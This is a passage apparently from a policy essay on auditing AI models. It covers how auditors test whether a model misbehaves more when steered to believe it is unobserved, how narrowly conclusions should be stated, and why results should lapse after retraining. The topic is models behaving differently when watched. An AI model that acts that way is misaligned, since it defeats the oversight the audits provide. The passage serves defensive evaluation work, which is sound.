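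The published conclusion should be narrower than the developer's claim and state only that the auditors found no increase of one point or more in the listed misbehaviours when they steered this version of the model towards believing it was unobserved. The report gives the margin of error, the results of the blind trial, the layers the auditors couldn't steer and the developer's reason for refusing access to those layers. It also includes the prompts and directions, unless publishing them would help someone misuse the model, in which case they remain available to regulators and later auditors.

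The main experiment might fit into the 20 business days mentioned in the EU code, but preparing 20 altered copies and repeating the work would take months. By then the developer may have released a new version. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse when the conditions behind them change. A developer that retrains the model should stop citing the result until someone has repeated at least the main test on the new version.
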